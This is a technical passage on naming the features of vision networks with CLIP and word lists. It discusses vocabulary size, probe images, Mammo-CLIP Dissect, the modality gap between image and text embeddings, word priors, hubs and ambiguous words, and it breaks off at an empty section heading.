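The 0.53, however, understates how well the method chooses, because many ImageNet classes have names of several words, such as "little blue heron", which no list of single words can match exactly. Even a perfect choice from the 20,000 words would score below 1. The table doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from this limit and how much from bad choices among the available words. One could find out by adding the 1,000 class names to the 20,000 common words and counting how often the method still picks the correct class name.

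### Longer lists add right answers and rivals

The labels improved when the list grew from 3,000 to 20,000 words, so the gain from better words outweighed the harm from new wrong ones. But output neurons benefit more from longer lists, because they stand for things like dog breeds and bird species, whose names are rare words. The longer list doesn't improve the label of a first-layer neuron that responds to purple if "purple" is already among the first 3,000 words.

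Once the right word is in the list, further words can only compete with it. Suppose that each wrong word has a probability p of scoring higher than the right one, independently of the others. Among n wrong words, the right one wins with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each wrong word independently has a one in 100,000 chance of outscoring the right word, the right word scores highest 97% of the time against 3,000 wrong words, 82% against 20,000 and 37% against 98,619, the length of the list assembled for *Sparse CLIP*. The one in 100,000 figure is invented, and the scores of real words aren't independent. "Spreadsheet" will almost never outscore "dog" on a dog feature, while "puppy" or "leash" might do so often. The harm from a longer list therefore depends on how many close neighbours of the right word it adds. Oikarinen and Weng's comparison stops at 20,000 words, and the improvement with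 longer lists that it found doesn't show that a list five times as long would do better still.

In practice, a wrong word can beat the right one even when both are in the list. Oikarinen and Weng's method named one neuron "zebra", although it probably detects stripes. The word "stripes" was in the same list, and the method gave that name to another neuron. Deleting "zebra" might correct this label, but any feature that does detect zebras would then lose its right name.

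With Oikarinen and Weng's SoftWPMI rule, a new word can even change the order of the old ones. The rule first converts CLIP's scores for an image into shares that add up to 1 over the whole list:

$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{im}}}{\sum_j e^{aP_{ij}}}$$

Here a is a constant and the sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. Adding a word lowers every other word's share, especially on images that the new word fits well. It also changes the rule's penalty for words that score well for every neuron. The size of this change varies from word to word, so two old words with nearly equal scores can swap places. This doesn't happen when naming by the cosine with a decoder vector, because each word's score doesn't depend on the other words in the list.

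### Words, phrases and false precision

Adding phrases to the list solves the bridge problem, but there are too many to try them all. A list of 20,000 words yields about 400 million ordered pairs. When Oikarinen and Weng tried two-word labels, they combined only the 100 best single words for each neuron, which leaves fewer than 10,000 pairs. This shortcut finds "christmas tree" only if "christmas" and "tree" are both among the neuron's 100 best words. Methods that write free descriptions don't need a list, but they also make errors.

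Rao and colleagues suggest that practitioners can use the vocabulary to control how detailed the names are, but a more detailed vocabulary doesn't make the features more detailed. They trained their autoencoder on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and found no features for very fine distinctions such as the body parts of birds. If the vocabulary included "red beak" and "yellow beak", a bird feature might get one of these names without responding to beaks.

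The bird names in Rao and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, such as "sparrow" and "crow", may be too specific. The researchers attribute such names to the level of detail in CC3M and in the vocabulary. A feature called "sparrow" might respond to small perching birds in general, and a single-word list has no entry for that group.

A word in the list may also name something the model can't reliably detect. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained simple classifiers on a network's features to predict the concepts that researchers use in explanations. The concepts were often harder to predict than the classes they were meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen-door", and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a model can recognise a bathroom more reliably than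 a countertop, it probably doesn't use the countertop to recognise the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore want explanations to use only concepts that are easy to learn, which would shorten most lists.

They also recommend showing a person at most 32 concepts in an explanation, though the vocabulary used for naming can be longer. Their 125 participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when an explanation used eight concepts, and 57% when it used 32.

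### When the pictures are at fault

A bad name can seem to result from a missing word when the probe images are the cause. In Oikarinen and Weng's tests, replacing ImageNet's photos with the tiny CIFAR-100 images lowered the sentence-encoder similarity from 0.53 to 0.37, even though the list of 20,000 words stayed the same. Cutting the list to 3,000 words lowered the similarity by less.

Ramaswamy and colleagues saw similar effects with Network Dissection, which takes its vocabulary from the labels of its probe images. They labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. Sixty neurons got very different names, while some of the others got names that differed only in wording or detail, such as "plant" and "potted-plant".

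| Neuron | Label from Pascal (overlap score) | Label from ADE20k (overlap score) |
|---|---|---|
| 446 | tv (0.086) | pool-table (0.193) |
| 384 | bicycle (0.201) | washer (0.043) |
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |
| 386 | bus (0.200) | autobus (0.067) |

Changing the collection changes both the pictures and the word list, so it isn't always clear which caused a different result. For neuron 257, the word list can be ruled out. ADE20k has a label for buses, since neuron 386 received it, yet neuron 257 was named "tent". The difference must lie in the images or in how people labelled them.

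Neuron 257 also shows that a low threshold helps little. Network Dissection accepts any label with an overlap score above 0.04, and "tent" scored 0.042. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether neurons that get different names from two image collections might respond to both concepts. They found that the name from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which makes this less likely. They advise choosing probe images that resemble the model's training data.

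### Mammography

A general vocabulary is missing the most words in specialist fields. Radiologists describe mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with terms like "amorphous calcification" that no list of common words contains. Adding these terms to the list helps only if CLIP's text encoder has learned which images they go with. Oikarinen and Weng warn that their method may fail on networks for specialised tasks, such as classifying astronomical images, unless a CLIP-like model for that field replaces CLIP.

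*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the vocabulary and the labelling model. The new labeller was Mammo-CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained together on mammograms and radiology reports. The new vocabulary, compiled with two radiologists, had 763 entries: 369 mammography terms, many of them phrases, and 394 everyday words for materials, natural things, objects and colours.

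For some neurons, the new labels got the main keyword right. One neuron's five best entries all contained "calcification", and its five top-activating images all showed calcifications, which appear as bright spots. The other words in the entries were less reliable. With a radiologist's help, Salahuddin and colleagues confirmed "benign skin calcification", "cluster calcification" and "benign calcification". None of the five images showed "secretory calcification". A single image can't confirm "stable calcification", because "stable" means that the spots haven't changed over time.

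Another neuron responded to breast implants, and one of its best-matching labels was "peri-implant fluid", which isn't visible on mammograms. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the labelling method sometimes matches only the keyword in a phrase. A long specialist label can therefore correctly identify a calcification but wrongly call it benign, and whether it is benign matters more to a patient.

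Keyword matching also complicates the researchers' comparison of networks before and after further training. After one network was tuned to detect suspicious calcifications, its last layer matched seven terms for calcification shape, up from four. Most of the added terms described benign types. The tuning may have helped the network distinguish benign calcifications, which can be larger and denser than malignant ones. But the researchers note that the change may reflect the keyword more than any finer distinction.

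They also looked at which terms the mammography-trained network had not learned. They counted an entry as learned if its score reached the mean score for the layer. By this rule, the network had learned 298 of the 763 entries, including 240 mammography terms and 58 everyday words. Because the threshold is relative, some entries would count as learned even in a layer where every match is poor.

After removing near-duplicates, Salahuddin and colleagues were left with 54 unlearned mammography terms. Twenty-four, such as "saline" and "radial folds", belong to ultrasound or MRI, so their absence is reassuring. Six involve architectural distortion, a subtle change in breast tissue that does matter on mammograms. The researchers suspect it was too rare in the training data. However, the network they labelled was Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder, so if that encoder can't recognise architectural distortion,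 the labeller can't either. The test therefore can't distinguish a concept the network hasn't learned from a term the labeller can't match to images.

### The model or the labeller?

Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that training on mammograms gives a network more clinically relevant concepts than training on ImageNet. Their main comparison supports this only weakly, because it changes the labeller along with the network. They labelled the mammography network with Mammo-CLIP, and the ImageNet network with its own image encoder and a text encoder trained on biomedical writing. By their description, these last two encoders had not been trained together on images and reports. If so, nothing in training would have placed a word's vector near the vectors of matching images, and names such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet" for neurons probed with mammograms may be close to arbitrary.

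An appendix to the study varies the ingredients further:

| Probe images | Labeller | Network with higher scores and more concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Different for each network | Mammography-trained |
| Mammograms and ImageNet photos | Different for each network | Mammography-trained |
| ImageNet photos | General CLIP for both | ImageNet-trained |

In the only comparison with a shared labeller, the ranking reverses. The ImageNet network even matched more of the mammography terms than the network trained on mammograms, although it can't have learned those terms from ImageNet and the probe images were photos of dogs and everyday objects. The count of "learned concepts" therefore depends heavily on the labeller and the probe images. This comparison is also biased, since ImageNet photos favour the network trained on them.

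Researchers reproducing the work later applied the framework to a ResNet-101 built for breast screening and trained on images without text. They found weaker matches and more names from outside mammography than for Mammo-CLIP's encoder, and suggested that models trained only on images may be harder to explain to clinicians.

The result may simply reflect weaker matches between the ResNet-101's neurons and the listed words. Everyday words make up 52% of the original vocabulary, so a neuron that matches nothing well and gets an essentially random entry will receive an everyday word about half the time. With a similar list, weaker matches alone would produce more non-mammography names, whatever the ResNet-101 had learned. Mammo-CLIP's encoder also had an advantage, because the labeller computes its word scores from that same encoder's output. The two networks also differ in architecture and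 training data, as well as in whether they trained with text.

A fairer test would use the same probe mammograms, vocabulary and labeller for both networks, and the labeller would be unrelated to either. It would also include an untrained network, like the random-weight control that Ke and colleagues ran on the infant model, to show how many clinical names appear by chance. Finally, it would measure how well the ResNet-101 classifies the probe images, which the reproduction didn't do. If the network detects cancer accurately in those mammograms while its neurons are given names like "goblet", the names are much more likely to be at fault.

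## Does the gap between image and text embeddings change which word wins?

CLIP's training pulls each photo towards its own caption, but the image vectors still end up in one region of the shared space and the text vectors in another. Nearest-word naming compares vectors across this gap. Moving all the text vectors by the same amount does not change how CLIP ranks words for a single feature, so the distance itself does not distort the names. The average image vector does distort them, because it lies closer to some words than to others.

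Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named the separation the modality gap. They embedded 5,000 photos from COCO and a caption for each, averaged the image vectors and the text vectors separately, and took the difference between the two means:

$$\Delta = m_I - m_T$$

For CLIP this difference had a length of 0.82. Since every vector has length 1, a gap of that size limits the average cosine between a photo and its own caption to about 0.66, however good the captions are. Liang and colleagues found the same separation in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

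Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, also found that the gap lies almost entirely along one direction. In the 23 combinations of encoder and dataset they measured, that direction accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means. A vector's position along it was enough to tell whether the vector came from an image or a text.

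### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues trace the gap partly to the encoders' state before training. A neural network tends to produce vectors that point in similar directions, whatever its input. Pairs of photos had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 in CLIP's image encoder, and pairs of captions averaged 0.51 in its text encoder, whereas random directions in a space of that size would average about 0. The average was 0.99 in a ResNet with random weights, and networks given random noise instead of photos showed the same effect. When the researchers gave the same data to one network with 25 different sets of random weights, each set put the vectors in a different place. CLIP's two encoders start from different random weights, so their vectors are already separated before training.

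Training doesn't close the gap, though in principle it could. Liang and colleagues trained one CLIP model from the usual initialization, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. They trained another after rotating the text vectors to nearly overlap the image vectors, and its gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The loss therefore creates a gap even when there is almost none at the start, and the usual initialization makes it wider.

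In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) offer a theory of why the loss does this. It depends on the temperature, which CLIP divides every similarity by before computing the loss. CLIP's temperature settles at 0.01 during training, which multiplies all differences between scores by 100. At this temperature, a mistake the model can't avoid adds a lot to the loss, and the model can reduce that amount by squeezing all the scores together.

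In an invented example, an image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.32 with a wrong one. If these are the only two captions compared, the loss is 2.13 at a temperature of 0.01. Halving the difference between the scores to 0.01 lowers the loss to 1.31, although the wrong caption still scores higher. If the model gets another image right, with scores of 0.40 and 0.30, halving the difference raises the loss by less than 0.01. Shrinking the differences therefore lowers the overall loss as long as some mistakes remain. At a temperature of 1, halving the difference would lower the loss on the first image only from 0.703 to 0.698.

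When captions all have nearly the same similarity to an image, they form a tight cluster at some distance from it, and that distance is the gap. Mager and colleagues tested this prediction with two image encoders that started from identical weights and were given differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. The encoders' outputs drifted 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, compared with 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09.

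Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) argue in *It's Not a Modality Gap* that the gap between image and text embeddings has little to do with images and text as such, and they propose calling it a "contrastive gap". They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, lined up the two at the start, and trained them on pairs of identical images. The loss fell to zero, but a simple classifier could still tell the encoders' outputs apart perfectly. They attribute the gap to the number of dimensions. Ordinary training on photos and captions closed the gap when the vectors had three numbers instead of 512.

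In the experiment with identical images, however, the distance between the two means was only 0.06, which is enough to separate two sets of vectors but far smaller than CLIP's gap. Mager and colleagues' theory would explain the small value, because narrowing the range of its scores helps a model little once it makes no mistakes.

Mistakes are unavoidable in CLIP's real training data because a caption mentions only a few of the things in a photo. If a batch contains 200 photos of dogs and one of the captions is just "my dog", no encoder can reliably tell which photo it belongs to. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, consider this imbalance of information between photo and caption the main cause of the gap. They trained models on altered digits while varying how many of a digit's properties its caption mentioned, and also manipulated the captions of a large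 collection of web images. They conclude that the gap is a by-product of how the model handles uncertainty.

Mager and colleagues present their theory as an alternative to explanations based on the data, and their digit experiment used no captions. It did use random crops, rotations and noise, though, which can make two different sevens hard to tell apart. To that extent the two accounts seem compatible, with poor captions causing the unavoidable mistakes and a low temperature turning them into a gap.

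The second effect in Schrodi and colleagues' title is object bias. Captions usually name objects and often omit colours, textures and other attributes. The image encoder doesn't receive the caption, so it does best to encode whatever captions usually mention when it is in the picture. The caption of a zebra photo will probably contain "zebra" but not "stripes". This may partly explain why a stripe-detecting neuron got the name "zebra" in Oikarinen and Weng's study, although nobody has tested that. Schrodi and colleagues also found that a model with less object bias isn't necessarily better at recognising attributes.

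### A bonus for some words

To see what the gap does to a name, write the vector of each word as the mean text vector plus the word's own deviation from it:

$$t_j = m_T + w_j$$

Take m_T to be the mean over the vocabulary, so that the deviations w_j average to zero. Write the mean vector of a feature's top-activating images in the same way, as m_I + u, where u is the difference between those images and an average image. The score of word j is the dot product of the two:

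$$(m_I+u)\cdot(m_T+w_j)= m_I\cdot m_T + u\cdot m_T + m_I\cdot w_j + u\cdot w_j$$

(Cosine similarity would also divide by the length of the feature's vector, which is the same for every word.) The first two terms don't contain w_j, so they can't affect which word wins. That leaves

$$u\cdot w_j + m_I\cdot w_j$$

The term u·w_j measures how well the word fits what is special about this feature's images, and m_I·w_j measures how well it fits an average image. The second term doesn't depend on the feature, so a word with a high value gets the same bonus for every feature. Such a bonus is a word prior, a score that a word tends to get regardless of the feature. The text encoder's bias toward certain words is another source of word priors.

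Here is an invented case with two words:

| | Fit to this feature (u·w) | Bonus (m_I·w) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Word B | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Word A wins because its bonus is larger, even though word B fits the feature three times as well. Subtracting the image mean from the feature's vector removes the bonus column, and then word B wins, 0.03 to 0.01.

The smaller u is, the more the bonus determines which word wins. The invented feature that was equally active on all three example images is an extreme case. Its average vector is the image mean, so u is zero and its name, "car", came entirely from the bonus. Subtracting the mean gives every word a score of zero, so none wins. Real features with no clear theme should behave similarly, because their top-activating images together look like an average sample of the collection. Many of them would then share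 the few names with the largest bonuses.

The text mean m_T has dropped out of the ranking, so shifting every text vector by the same amount, even far enough to place the words among the images, would not change any feature's name. Closing the gap also doesn't guarantee that the bonus disappears. If the two means coincide at some point m, each word still gets a bonus of m·w_j. The bonus disappears for all words only if their vectors extend equally far in the direction of the image mean.

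In CLIP-Dissect, the bonus adds the same constant, positive or negative, to a word's similarity with every image. This constant affects plain cosine similarity but not correlation. SoftWPMI counters the bonus less directly, by penalizing words that score well for every neuron.

### Decoder vectors

A dictionary feature named from its decoder vector may avoid the bonus. If the autoencoder's constant offset b takes up the image mean, the decoder vectors only need to describe how an image departs from the average. The score of word j for a decoder vector v is then

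$$v\cdot t_j = v\cdot m_T + v\cdot w_j$$

and m_I doesn't appear. If the autoencoder has no offset, or one far from the mean, the active features have to supply the mean between them. A single feature that is active for every image might do it, or many features might each contain a share. In the second case the bonus returns, in proportion to the share. A researcher can check a finished dictionary by computing the cosine between m_I and each decoder vector. If most of the cosines are clearly positive, the vectors probably contain part of the mean.

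The term v·m_T doesn't change how words rank for a single feature, but it varies from feature to feature and so distorts comparisons between them. Suppose it is 0.15 for one feature, whose best word adds 0.05, and 0.02 for another, whose best word adds 0.12. The first feature has the higher alignment score, 0.20 against 0.14, though its best word stands out much less from the rest of the list. In Rao and colleagues' small user study, higher alignment scores were associated with better names, which suggests that the distortion isn't overwhelming in their dictionary.

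This term equals the feature's average score over the whole vocabulary, so subtracting that average removes it. SemanticLens instead subtracts the score of an empty text. This also cancels the part that comes from m_T, but replaces it with the feature's similarity to whatever is specific to the empty text. Neither subtraction changes m_I·w_j.

### Subtracting the means

The direct remedy for the bonus is mean-centring, which subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each text vector. Sharma and Saxena tested it on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels a photo with the nearest class name. They used three encoders and five datasets, calculating the means on half of each dataset and measuring accuracy on the other half. Centring raised accuracy by an average of 2.47 percentage points.

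They also tried a smaller correction, subtracting from the image embeddings only the part of their mean that lies along the dominant direction of the gap. This removes part of each class name's bonus. It changed 27% of the predictions, which suggests how much a fixed bonus can matter even in a short list of classes. But average accuracy fell from 60.71% to 58.65%. The correction turned 7.82% of the answers from right to wrong and 5.76% from wrong to right, and the other changes replaced one wrong class with another.

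Removing part of the bias hurts even though removing all of it helps, possibly because the parts of a word's bonus offset each other. If a word gets +0.05 along the dominant direction and −0.04 along the others, its total bonus is only 0.01, and removing the first part leaves it with −0.04. The full centring also rescaled the vectors to length 1, so the two results aren't a clean comparison.

Rescaling can matter a great deal. Accuracy fell by 2.13 points when Sharma and Saxena deleted the dominant direction from the vectors, and by 9.14 points when they also rescaled what was left. In naming, rescaling the centred text vectors divides each word's score, u·w_j, by the length of w_j, the word's deviation from the text mean. This favours words close to the mean. If two words score 0.030 and 0.025 and their deviations have lengths 0.6 and 0.4, the first word wins before rescaling and the second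 wins after it. The derivation gives no reason to prefer either result.

Centring feature vectors also requires choosing which images to average. The probe images are the natural choice, but their mean includes whatever they have in common. If the probe images are all dog photos, subtracting the mean removes most of what "dog" would match. The remainder can still distinguish a poodle feature from a beagle feature, but not a feature that responds to every dog from one that responds to nothing in particular.

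Classification tests are the closest available evidence, but their candidates are all class names, often for the same kind of thing, so the candidates' bonuses may be fairly similar. A list of 20,000 common words also contains words such as "photo" and "specified", so the bonuses probably vary more and centring may change more of the winners. Naming ResNet-50's output neurons from the common words plus the class names, before and after centring, would show how much centring matters.

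Centring matters even more for methods that describe a vector with several words at once. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) is the best-known example. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it, SpLiCE takes an image vector x and a matrix D whose columns are the text vectors of a fixed vocabulary, and looks for the word weights c that minimise

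$$\|x - Dc\|_2^2+\lambda\|c\|_1$$

The first part is the error in rebuilding the image vector from words. The second part penalizes the weights, so that most of them become zero. Each word's weight depends on the others, unlike its score in nearest-word naming. Once "dog" has a large weight, adding "puppy" reduces the error only a little. But if x still contains the image mean, some words get weight for reproducing the gap instead of describing the picture. SpLiCE explains single images, but one could apply the same calculation to a feature's average vector, to get "christmas" and "tree" together without listing every phrase.

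### A small gap is no guarantee

Another approach is to remove the gap during training. In standard training, the wrong answers for an image are all texts, so nothing discourages images from clustering far from all the texts. Mager and colleagues swap some of the images and texts in each batch, so the wrong answers include other images. If the images then cluster together, an image ends up closer to a wrong image than to its own caption, and the loss rises.

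They tuned a CLIP model on COCO with this loss and with several others, and then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

| Training | Gap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, temperature about 0.01 | 0.88 | 51.9% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 46.3% |
| Extra terms from Fahim and colleagues | 0.12 | 43.6% |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 15.5% |

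Two of these models have a gap of 0.12, but their accuracies differ by more than ten points. The model with the smallest gap has by far the lowest accuracy.

The fourth row conflicts with a claim by Fahim and colleagues, who added loss terms that reward the model for placing matched pairs close together and for spreading all vectors evenly. They report that these terms cut the gap from 0.66 to 0.08 and improved zero-shot classification. The results may differ because Fahim and colleagues started by replacing CLIP's last layer with a new, randomly initialised one that produced shorter vectors. Training with the standard loss therefore also had to relearn much of the mapping, which may have made it easier to beat.

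Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 existing models and found that those with larger gaps did slightly better, if anything. But bigger models tend to have both larger gaps and higher accuracy, and after controlling for size and similar factors, a smaller gap went with better performance. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders from scratch. As the text encoder grew, the gap mostly shrank, while for most image encoders zero-shot performance rose and then fell. The distance between matched pairs and the evenness with which the image vectors were spread together accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in performance among models left out of the fit. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis that also linked zero-shot classification performance to even spread rather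 than to the gap, though closing the gap did help with finding the right caption for an image.

Changing the gap after training has had small and inconsistent effects. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors closer together or further apart to find the best gap for each of five tasks. A wider gap was best for three tasks and a narrower one for two. The largest gain was on satellite photos, from 54.1% to 56.5%, and the other gains were all under one percentage point.

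Schrodi and colleagues think that shifts of this kind fail because images and texts have different neighbours. For each class, they ranked the other classes by closeness, once using average image vectors and once using text vectors, and compared the two rankings. Most comparisons scored close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (same order) to 1 (reverse order), which is what two unrelated rankings would give. This probably overstates the problem for naming, because most of the ranking concerns distant classes, and whether "truck" is closer to "apple" or to "whale" matters little when the feature responds to cats. But no constant shift can fix the differences that do exist among close neighbours, such as "cat" and "kitten".

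### Features that respond only to images

The gap can also divide a dictionary in two. *Sparse CLIP* reports that Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on both the image and the text vectors of existing CLIP models, and that most of the resulting features were active only for images or only for texts. This is unsurprising given the gap, because a feature becomes active when a vector reaches far enough in some direction, and the gap shifts image vectors further than text vectors in any direction that leans towards the images.

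A feature that is active on photos of dogs may therefore stay at zero for the word "dog". Its decoder vector still has a closest word, but that name depends only on the geometry of the embedding space, and feeding the word to the autoencoder can't confirm it.

*Sparse CLIP* avoids the problem by building the sparse features into CLIP's own training. The method lengthens the output vector 72 times, to 55,296 numbers, and sets all negative values to zero. In the sparser of its two large models, only about 0.5% of the numbers are above zero for a typical input. Each number is a feature. The loss compares images with texts through these same numbers, so a feature contributes to a match only if it is active for both. Most features already responded to both after the first 1% of training.

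Finding the word that activates a feature most doesn't use the average image vector, so the bonus m_I·w_j can't arise. A word could still win too often by activating many features strongly. Whether the winning word describes the feature's images depends on how well training has aligned words with images. The evidence for this alignment is a set of examples in which the top words and top images agree, with no measured error rate for the names.

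The loss in accuracy is small. The less sparse of the two models reached 77.1% on ImageNet, against 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained the same way, and was slightly better on average over six such tests. It was worse at matching photos with captions, ranking a correct caption first for 59.9% of photos instead of 62.7%. The method produces a new model with readable features but can't name the features of an existing one, which is a larger limitation for an auditor.

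Some published examples also show that a feature can respond to both images and text and still be hard to name. One feature's top images show British currency, buildings and food, while the words that activate it most are mainly the names of cities. The researchers call it "British". If it were named after its single most active word, it could well be named after a city, as happened to the bridge features when "bridge" was missing from the list.

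## Which words does CLIP's text encoder favour?

A word prior gives some words a higher starting score for every feature. Mathematically, this advantage comes from the mean image vector, but which words have it depends on what the text encoder learned from captions.

Even a perfectly trained CLIP would favour general words. For a loss like CLIP's, the ideal scores, apart from their scale and a constant, are

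$$s(x,t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}$$

where p(t|x) is the probability that image x has the caption t, and p(t) is the probability that a random image has it.

In an invented example, each caption is a single word. "Photo" is equally likely for every image, so it scores 0. One image in 1,000 shows a heron, and for all other images "heron" is 50 times less likely than it is on average. Using natural logarithms, "heron" then scores 6.9 on herons and −3.9 on everything else. Its average score is about −3.9, far below that of "photo". If a word's score for a feature is its average over the feature's top-activating images, "heron" beats "photo" only when more than 36% of those images show herons. With a smaller share, the feature is named "photo".

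A word's frequency alone gives it no advantage in this formula, because the formula divides by p(t). A rare word and a common word that fit the same images equally well get the same score.

### Common words in captions

CLIP models seem to favour frequent words. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) studied prompts such as "a photo of a …", which are completed with a class name. Prompts with words that were frequent in the training data tended to score higher whatever the image showed. This correlation was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers subtracted each prompt's average score over a wide range of random training images.

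Applied to a vocabulary, this correction ranks the words as subtracting the image mean would, and it needs only one average per word.

How much the subtraction helps depends on the rest of the method. *CARPRT* (2026), which chooses prompt weights separately for each class, re-tested it and found that it noticeably improved the earlier prompt-weighting method but helped CARPRT only a little. Both tests concern classification, so neither shows how many feature names would change.

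Frequency also affects how accurately CLIP matches a word to images. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency in the training data raises CLIP's accuracy on that concept by about the same number of percentage points. The trend held for five architectures, four training sets and three ways of wording the prompt. This suggests that nearest-word naming can reject a rare word even when it is right, because CLIP hasn't learned well which images the word goes with, a problem that subtracting an average score can't fix.

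### Hubs

In research on image search, a hub is an item that is a nearest neighbour of unusually many other items. *Balance Act* (2023) reports that hubs are common in searches between text and images, video or audio, and that they make the results worse. *NeighborRetr* (2025) ran text queries through CLIP and counted how often each image was among the 15 nearest to a query. Some images appeared for many queries, and many hardly ever appeared.

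The hubs in that count are images, whereas a hub in nearest-word naming would be a word chosen as the name for many features. Counting how often each name occurs could reveal such words. Oikarinen and Weng show a possible case in an early layer of ResNet-50, where four of the most interpretable neurons are named "snorkeling". A captioning method called MILAN described three of them in terms of blue or green objects and the fourth as "underwater". Early layers mostly detect simple patterns, so these neurons are more likely to be detecting a shade of blue-green than snorkelling. But four neurons that detect similar colours could all get the same wrong name even if the word is not a hub in general.

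A frequent name can also be correct. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to label the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of another ResNet-50, and 146 of them were labelled "dog". The next most common label, "insect", went to 34. Dog breeds make up 118 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a network trained on those classes could plausibly have 7% of its neurons respond to dogs. One could distinguish a correct frequent name from a hub by using the same word list to name features from an unrelated network, where a hub should also be frequent.

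### Prompt wording and the empty prompt

CLIP learned from captions, which are rarely single words, so naming methods often put each vocabulary entry into a template. SemanticLens averages the text vectors from several templates, including "a <concept>" and "an image of a close up of <concept>".

Dreyer and colleagues tested the effect with generated images. For each label t, an image generator produced 40 pictures, and the researchers calculated a neuron's average activation a(t) on them. A neuron's label then received the score

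$$\phi=\frac{a(\text{label})-\min_t a(t)}{\max_t a(t)-\min_t a(t)}$$

which is 1 if no other label's pictures activate the neuron more strongly. They averaged this over five networks and three vocabularies. For scale, random labels scored between 0.06 and 0.25 in these networks' last layers.

| Method and CLIP model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens, OpenAI's CLIP | 0.454 | 0.518 |
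| SemanticLens, CLIP trained on LAION | 0.435 | 0.491 |
| SemanticLens, MobileCLIP-S2 | 0.497 | 0.542 |
| CLIP-Dissect, OpenAI's CLIP | 0.577 | 0.586 |
| CLIP-Dissect, CLIP trained on LAION | 0.569 | 0.580 |
| CLIP-Dissect, MobileCLIP-S2 | 0.576 | 0.576 |

Templates help SemanticLens in every row and hardly matter for CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect may have less to gain from better wording because it already penalises words that score well everywhere, but the study didn't test this.

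Templates such as "an image of" add content, and the empty-prompt subtraction in SemanticLens is meant to remove its influence. Dreyer and colleagues write that the subtraction leads to more faithful labels and point to experiments in the same appendix. But the ablation there compares results with and without the template, not with and without the subtraction. The subtraction also can't change which label wins.

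The subtraction does matter for comparisons between features. Suppose an auditor searches a network for "watermark", and neuron A has a similarity of 0.24 to that text and 0.22 to the empty template, while neuron B has 0.21 and 0.15. A ranks first on raw similarity, but after the subtraction B leads by 0.06 to 0.02. The subtraction also affects which features get a label. In one analysis, SemanticLens discarded neurons whose best score was below 0.025, which would exclude A if "watermark" were its best label.

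### Words with two meanings

Ambiguity, unlike a word prior, affects only features that match one of a word's meanings or one of the words in a phrase.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues looked for images that CLIP scores highly for an ImageNet class they don't belong to, and traced the scores to dictionary features that contributed more than expected. They found 76 cases due to words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine. Another 78 were due to compound nouns. For example, "cabbage butterfly" can match pictures of cabbages because its text vector also partly represents the vegetable.

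Classifiers trained directly on the image embeddings handled these cases much better. The image vectors evidently separate birds from machines, so the confusion must come from the text side. The researchers measured the AUC, here the chance that an image of the right class scores higher than a misleading one. Using the full ImageNet class name, which often lists synonyms, instead of the short form raised the AUC by 0.135 for words with several meanings and by 0.060 for compound nouns. Adding only a template changed it by 0.020 and −0.001 respectively, less than the standard error in both cases.

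This study fixes a text and asks which images score highest. Naming fixes a feature and asks which text scores highest, so a failure in the study doesn't have to produce a wrong name. These invented similarities show the difference:

| | Cabbage feature | Butterfly feature |
|---|---|---|
| cabbage | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| cabbage butterfly | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| butterfly | 0.14 | 0.28 |

In a search for "cabbage butterfly", cabbage photos score 0.25 and may rank above a blurred photo of the insect. The cabbage feature still gets the right name, because "cabbage" scores higher, at 0.30. It gets the wrong name only if "cabbage" is missing from the vocabulary. This can happen with lists of class names, which often contain a compound without its separate parts.

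A word with two meanings causes different problems. If a feature that responds to construction cranes is named "crane", the name is correct, but a reader may think of a bird. The correct word may also score lower than a less accurate word with a single meaning, such as "heron" for the bird. If the two meanings of "crane" had perpendicular vectors and the word's vector lay halfway between them, its cosine with each would be only 0.71. Replacing the entry with "crane, a bird" and "crane, a machine" should help with both problems, judging by the gains from longer class names.

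These 154 cases don't give an error rate for names, because the researchers searched for failures. They acknowledge that the CLIP model they used to label features may itself be affected by ambiguous language.

### Phrases as bags of words

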